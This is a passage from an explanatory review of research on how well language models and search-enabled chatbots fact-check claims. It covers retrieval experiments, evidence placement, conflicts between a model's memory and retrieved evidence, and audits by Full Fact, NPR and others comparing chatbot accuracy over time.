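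On 500 test claims, the model's accuracy was 0.600 without search and 0.574 with it, a difference of 13 claims that could easily be chance. Both scores are close to the 0.56 that a model would get by answering "supported" every time. Putta and colleagues suggest that search brought up cases that were outside the list or only loosely related to the claim. That could explain why the score for naming the right cases fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.212, but it doesn't directly explain a change in verdicts. The result is stronger evidence that search failed to help with a hard task than that it made verdicts worse.

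Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, found clearer evidence that retrieval can make verdicts worse. They had GPT-4o write 47 news reports from prompts that contained false details, such as a wrong date for a tennis final, and extracted 697 claims by hand. GPT-4o then judged each claim twice, once from memory and once with up to five Google results.

| GPT-4o's answer | 165 true claims, memory | 165 true claims, search | 532 false claims, memory | 532 false claims, search |
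|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| No verdict | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

Search raised GPT-4o's coverage from 55% to 84% of the claims but lowered its selective accuracy from 91% to 84%. It gave 144 more correct verdicts and 59 more wrong ones, which is an improvement unless a wrong verdict does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. On true claims, though, search led to fewer correct verdicts, more wrong ones and more abstentions.

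Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts made with search to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. Even an empty search changed GPT-4o's behaviour. Google found no results for 114 claims, and the model gave a verdict on 74 of them, 64 of which were correct. The researchers suspect that the empty results led the model to guess that the claim was false. Such guesses are usually right when three-quarters of the claims are false, as they were here, but they would be wrong about accurate reports of minor local events.

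Verdicts depend on the quality of the collection as well as the search. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 2,648 PolitiFact claims by American presidential candidates. The evidence came from 16,331 related Reddit documents. All eight models did worse with retrieval than without it. Unlike curated context, these posts were unchecked, and many argued for a side.

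Zeng and colleagues labelled a document "misleading" if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading only that document. The label depends on how GPT-4 responded, so some of these documents may be accurate ones that it misread. It is also unsurprising that similar models give wrong verdicts after reading them. The comparison that used the whole collection is less circular, since only 11% of the documents were labelled misleading and 73% were unrelated to the verdict. It shows what can happen when a search covers only Reddit, which is a harsher condition than most users face.

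### Where the evidence sits in a long prompt

Good evidence can also fail to help because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) placed gold evidence at eleven points in prompts of four lengths, from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They filled the rest of each prompt with text from Wikipedia's article about llamas. Five open models then judged claims from three datasets as supported or refuted.

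Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the beginning or end of the prompt and lowest when it was in between. Longer prompts also tended to reduce accuracy, though not steadily. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.62 from the claim alone and 0.82 with only the right evidence added. When that evidence was halfway through a 16,000-token prompt filled with text about llamas, the model scored 0.52, lower than with no evidence.

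Larger and newer models did better, but not perfectly. Bernardelle and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B, the most stable of the five models, beat its closed-book score on average wherever the evidence was placed. But with the evidence four-fifths of the way through the prompt, its best score at any prompt length was 0.57 on HOVER and 0.77 on ClimateFEVER, below the 0.64 and 0.82 it scored from the claim alone. Evidence at that position helped only on FEVEROUS.

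The experiment may understate the problem, because search results about the right people but the wrong event could be more distracting than a passage about llamas, which is easy to recognise as irrelevant. It also suggests sending the model fewer documents and putting the best ones at the start or end as a simple precaution.

### When memory and evidence disagree

Retrieved evidence can contradict the verdict a model would give from memory. Ideally, the model would keep a correct verdict when the evidence is false and change a wrong verdict when the evidence is accurate. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how often seven models did each.

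The researchers first asked each model several times for a verdict from memory, and called the model confident about a claim if all its verdicts matched. The claims came from PolitiFact, Snopes and a collection of numerical claims. The model then received accurate evidence if it had been wrong from memory, and a false version of that evidence if it had been right. GPT-4o wrote the false versions by replacing names and other key details or reversing the meaning. The table covers only claims on which the models were confident.

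| Model | Correct verdicts lost to false evidence | Wrong verdicts corrected by accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 51% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 31% |

Only DeepSeek-V3 was clearly more likely to be corrected than to be misled by false evidence. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B were more than twice as likely to be misled as corrected. A model's accuracy from memory was a poor predictor of how easily it was misled. Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the claims correctly before seeing any evidence, the highest score of the seven models, but only 45% after seeing false evidence.

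Accurate evidence was less likely to correct a model's wrong verdict when the model was confident, meaning that its earlier answers had varied little. This held for all seven models, although the difference was tiny for Mistral. Confidence was a less reliable safeguard for correct verdicts, and in two models, confident correct verdicts were easier to overturn than uncertain ones.

A model that readily accepts new evidence can appear to have good judgement if all the evidence is true. Sun and colleagues also tested true claims that the models had called false, all about events after the models' training cutoffs. Given accurate evidence, Llama 3 8B corrected 97% of its errors, while Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 26%. Llama would have ranked first in a test with only accurate evidence, but it was also the model that false evidence misled most often.

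The low correction rates probably overstate somewhat how often the models wrongly keep their verdicts. When a model is confidently "wrong" about a claim, the reference verdict is more likely than usual to be mistaken or debatable, and keeping the original answer would then be reasonable. GPT-4o's false evidence was also deliberately aimed at the claim, so it was more likely to mislead than most of what a search returns by accident. The models are small or well behind those now in use, and the largest Llama 3 model handled conflicts much better than the smaller ones.

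Sun and colleagues propose a way to choose between a model's memory and the retrieved evidence. The model judges the claim five times from memory and five times with the evidence, and the system uses the memory-based verdict if the answers from memory were clearly more consistent. When half of the evidence was false, six models using this method had an overall accuracy of 57 to 63%. That matched or beat most of the alternatives they tried, but it is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

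### Removing the evidence behind a verdict

A model that ignores its evidence is hard to detect when its memory and the evidence agree, because the verdict is the same either way. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A model judged a claim from a set of sentences and cited the ones it had used. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds.

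A model that relied entirely on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the relevant sentences are deleted. Every claim in the test had a definite reference verdict, so those answers would count as wrong and accuracy should fall towards zero. A low score after deletion is therefore the desired result. The table shows accuracy calculated from the published scores on FEVER, a large set of claims written from Wikipedia.

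| Model | All evidence | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to notice missing evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that ordinary models rely more on memory than on the evidence provided. The first deletion of cited sentences removed 44 to 75% of the four unmodified models' accuracy, and further deletions brought the total loss to 68 to 98%. Some of the correct verdicts that remained after the first deletion were also based on evidence, because another sentence in the document could still have settled the claim. However, GPT-4o mini and Llama still gave correct verdicts on a substantial minority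 of claims after four deletions, when little useful evidence can have been left.

Training made far more difference than the choice of model. Ordinary fine-tuning on claims with their evidence and correct verdicts raised Llama's accuracy to 96%, but deleting the evidence then hardly changed its answers, because the training data included no examples with missing evidence. Deng and colleagues' method adds those examples. It pairs each claim with a version of the document that lacks the key sentences and trains the model to answer "not enough information". The resulting model was just as accurate with full evidence and almost never gave a definite verdict without it.

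Such a model is useful to an editor who has to trace every verdict to a source, but it could not judge claims from memory when a search failed. With the keyword search that found 13% of AVeriTeC's annotated evidence, it would leave most claims undecided, including many that Claude judged correctly without any documents.

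## Chatbots with live search from one day to the next

Most experiments described so far gave a model a fixed set of documents or searched once for each claim. A commercial chatbot with live search answers a question about a rumour using whatever it finds on the web that day. Its answer can therefore change between right and wrong from one day to the next, even if the model stays the same.

### Why the answer can change when the model has not

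The variation can start before any search, because many chatbots decide for each question whether to search. The company's standing instructions influence that choice. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, compared the published instructions for two chatbots. Grok's encouraged deep and wide searches of the social network X, while under Claude's, web search was a tool that the user had to turn on. A company can rewrite such instructions at any time without retraining the model.

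When a chatbot searches the web, it may word its query differently each time, and the search engine may rank the same pages differently depending on the day or country.

The web changes too. In the first hours of a rumour, the only pages that mention it may be the ones spreading it, and reports that contradict it come later. Some chatbots may be unable to read those reports. The BBC, for example, restricts how AI companies' software can use its site. When Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots questions based on BBC stories, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none.

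Suzgun and colleagues also warn that a company can update a model, its search index or its safety filters without changing the model's name. When an answer changes, an outsider usually can't tell which part of the system caused the change.

### Ten weeks of the same questions

Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, has begun to track these changes by asking leading AI models the same questions every day. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers the first ten weeks. Full Fact's staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, using five criteria. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

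| Criterion | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Factuality | makes accurate claims and invents nothing |
| Transparency | cites good sources and admits uncertainty |
| Timeliness | gives current information and recognises when it may be out of date |
| Consistency | stays materially the same over time and when the question is reworded |
| Civic responsibility | is balanced on democratic questions and doesn't amplify misinformation |

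Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

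A chatbot should change its answer when a rule or figure changes, so consistency can conflict with being up to date. A daily test therefore needs reference answers that change when the facts do, or it will mark outdated answers as correct.

Asking every day catches errors that come and go. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, and its answers on different days are independent. A test on a single day has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The chance that 70 daily tests all miss it is 0.9⁷⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Daily testing can't make up for a narrow choice of subjects, though. With only 22 questions, the benchmark is better at revealing kinds of failure than at ranking chatbots that score within a few points of each other.

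### Before and after a fact-check

An earlier trial by Full Fact, reported in August 2026, comes closer to measuring how a published fact-check affects a chatbot's answer. From February, reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several models just before their article appeared and again afterwards. The models were ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini. Full Fact accessed them all through the companies' developer interfaces.

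In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors. Its published list has 33 entries from before the fact-checks appeared and six from after. Many of the 33 entries record mistakes by more than one model, making 60 errors by individual models. Grok appears in 23 of these entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so these counts can't be turned into error rates.

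Most of the errors were about images or videos, which account for 27 of the 33 earlier entries by a count of the list. In one, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight real. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. A model that can't open the link has to guess from the words around it, so some of these errors may reflect access to the post more than the model's ability to judge a picture.

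Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that few people use them through the developer channel. It said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, and by then the website could have found many of the fact-checks. The test doesn't show how the website would have answered before those fact-checks existed.

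Publication of a fact check often helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles in correcting their answers about two other claims. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

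Some of the corrections might have happened without a fact-check. Suppose a chatbot has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on any day. If a researcher picks out the questions it got wrong and asks them again, the chatbot will get about 60% of them right the second time, although nothing has changed. If fact-checks raise its chance to 80%, the researcher will see about 80% of the errors corrected, but the fact-checks will account for only 20 percentage points of that.

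The answers that cited Full Fact are good evidence that its articles made a difference in those cases. If Full Fact also repeated the questions that the models had first answered correctly, the near absence of new errors is further evidence against chance as the main explanation, because random variation should have made some of those answers wrong. Asking each question several times both before and after publication would give a clearer result.

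### Chatbots, AI summaries and search engines on foreign propaganda

The American broadcaster NPR reached a more favourable conclusion in the same month. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

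In mid-July they asked six chatbots with web access the 30 questions: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR also collected the ordinary search results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, along with the AI summaries that the first three sometimes show above their links.

An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. All six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

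The AI summaries debunked the narratives more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries were usually right, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, but Bing showed one for fewer than half, so Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

To compare these products with ordinary search, NPR looked only at failures to challenge the falsehood in any way. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The chatbots' advantage is more impressive because the standard for search engines was lenient. A first page of results passed if at least one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, whether or not that link refuted it. But readers have to work out the answer from a results page themselves, so a pass doesn't mean they would have found it.

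The effective sample is smaller than the 180 answers that six chatbots gave to 30 questions, because a single difficult narrative affects 12 of those answers. Retesting the same questions later would also be misleading, because a change in the results doesn't show that the product would do better on a new falsehood. Google told NPR that some of the answers had already changed, and the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce a summary.

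Chatbots have become much more willing to answer questions since 2024. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports a test of 100 questions just before that year's British general election, in which ChatGPT-4o was right 78% of the time and Perplexity 83%. Gemini declined to answer 90% of the questions. By September 2025, the chatbots in NewsGuard's regular audit answered every prompt, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), and many had added web search.

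In that audit, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Part of the rise may result directly from chatbots answering more questions, since a chatbot that declines a question can't repeat the falsehood in it. NewsGuard also found that live search had led chatbots to unreliable outlets, including Russian sites that imitated established newspapers. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots and ten false claims, close to the share of answers that failed to debunk the narratives in NPR's test.

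### Six chatbots on the day's news

The highest scores come from the audit by Suzgun and colleagues, who tested whether chatbots could find facts in the news within about a day of publication. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, a language model wrote 25 questions from that day's stories on each of six regional BBC services. Six models with search turned on then answered all 2,100 questions, choosing from five options for each.

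The last column of the table covers a smaller test of four models, in which the researchers changed a detail in each question to make its premise false.

| Model | All six services | US & Canada | Hindi | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% | 46% |
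| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | – |

The multiple-choice format raised these scores. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without the answer options, and average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. The models' ranking stayed the same.

Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9 to 91.3% for the other five services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that even without GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5 to 8% elsewhere.

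Suzgun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to search. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12% and answered 10%. The BBC Hindi story gave 7%. English Wikipedia was the most cited source for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. The test's design probably widened the gap, because all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages, and because BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which the models found harder in every language.

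Three language models also sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7% it had used a related source with different details. Only 3.3% were misreadings of the right source. These shares are approximate, since all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. A chatbot's own model may also have contributed to the failures to find the right source, because it may write the query and choose among the results.

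The audit says little about day-to-day consistency, although it ran for two weeks, because the questions were new each day. GPT-5's daily score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. That is almost exactly what chance would produce if a model with a constant accuracy of 85% answered 150 new questions a day:

standard deviation = √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 150) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

The other models' scores also varied about as much as this formula predicts. There was no sign that the chatbots were generally more accurate on some days than on others, but any of them might still have answered the same question differently on Sunday and Monday.

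### Why the tests give such different impressions

The tests in these reports measured different things, so a reader could conclude either that chatbots get nearly everything right or that they can't be trusted with photographs.

| Test | Subject | What counted as a failure | Had someone already published the answer? | Tested without search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, before publication | claims under investigation, mostly images | a major error | often not | no |
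| NPR | state propaganda up to seven months old | anything short of a clear debunking | often | no |
| Suzgun and colleagues | details in that day's news | choosing the wrong option | yes, in a BBC story | yes |

Full Fact started with claims that were misleading people and reported only the errors, whereas Suzgun and colleagues started with facts that a major news organisation had just published. A chatbot that performed equally well in both settings could therefore look dangerous in Full Fact's report and excellent in Suzgun and colleagues'.

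How answers are scored matters as much. NPR judged the gist of each answer and didn't check every sentence. In *Introducing NewsBench*, forumai counted an answer to a news question as faulty if it contained even one verifiable error, such as a wrong date. About 30% of answers did, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Longer answers are more likely to fail under this rule. If an answer makes 15 factual statements and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%.

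NPR's chatbots usually rejected false premises, but GPT-5 scored only 19% when Suzgun and colleagues altered the questions. This is the largest contrast, and it may be explained by whether someone had already published the answer. The propaganda stories had been circulating for up to seven months, long enough for others to refute them. Suzgun and colleagues had invented the altered details, so nobody could have published a refutation. In one question, they took a figure of 53% from a BBC story and credited it to the wrong organisation. To be correct, a chatbot had to notice the mismatch and answer that it had insufficient information, rather than choose 53%.

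The format made this test harder too. In its reasoning, Claude flagged 78% of the false premises, but it chose the right option for only 46% of the questions. A user might have seen those warnings in a conversation.

Only Suzgun and colleagues ran the same models with search turned off. On the US and Canada questions, accuracy fell to between 51 and 61%, where guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 lost 31 points and Grok 4 lost 46. Search helped far more here than in the PolitiFact experiments that blocked fact-checks, where it added 3 to 8 points, probably because each answer was a detail that a news story stated outright. In Hindi, where search worked less well, it added only about 15 points for GPT-5.

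The NPR and Full Fact tests can't separate search from memory in this way. A chatbot might reject a story about Ukraine bombing its own monastery because it found a news report, or because its training data contained many similar Russian claims. Full Fact's trial could answer the question with one addition, which is to put each question to the same model with search on and with search off, both before and after the fact-check appears. The effect of publication through search would then be:

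(accuracy after − accuracy before, with search) − (accuracy after − accuracy before, without search)

If the model itself stays the same, the second bracket should be close to zero. A large value would mean that the company had updated the model between the two rounds, or that much of the change was due to chance.
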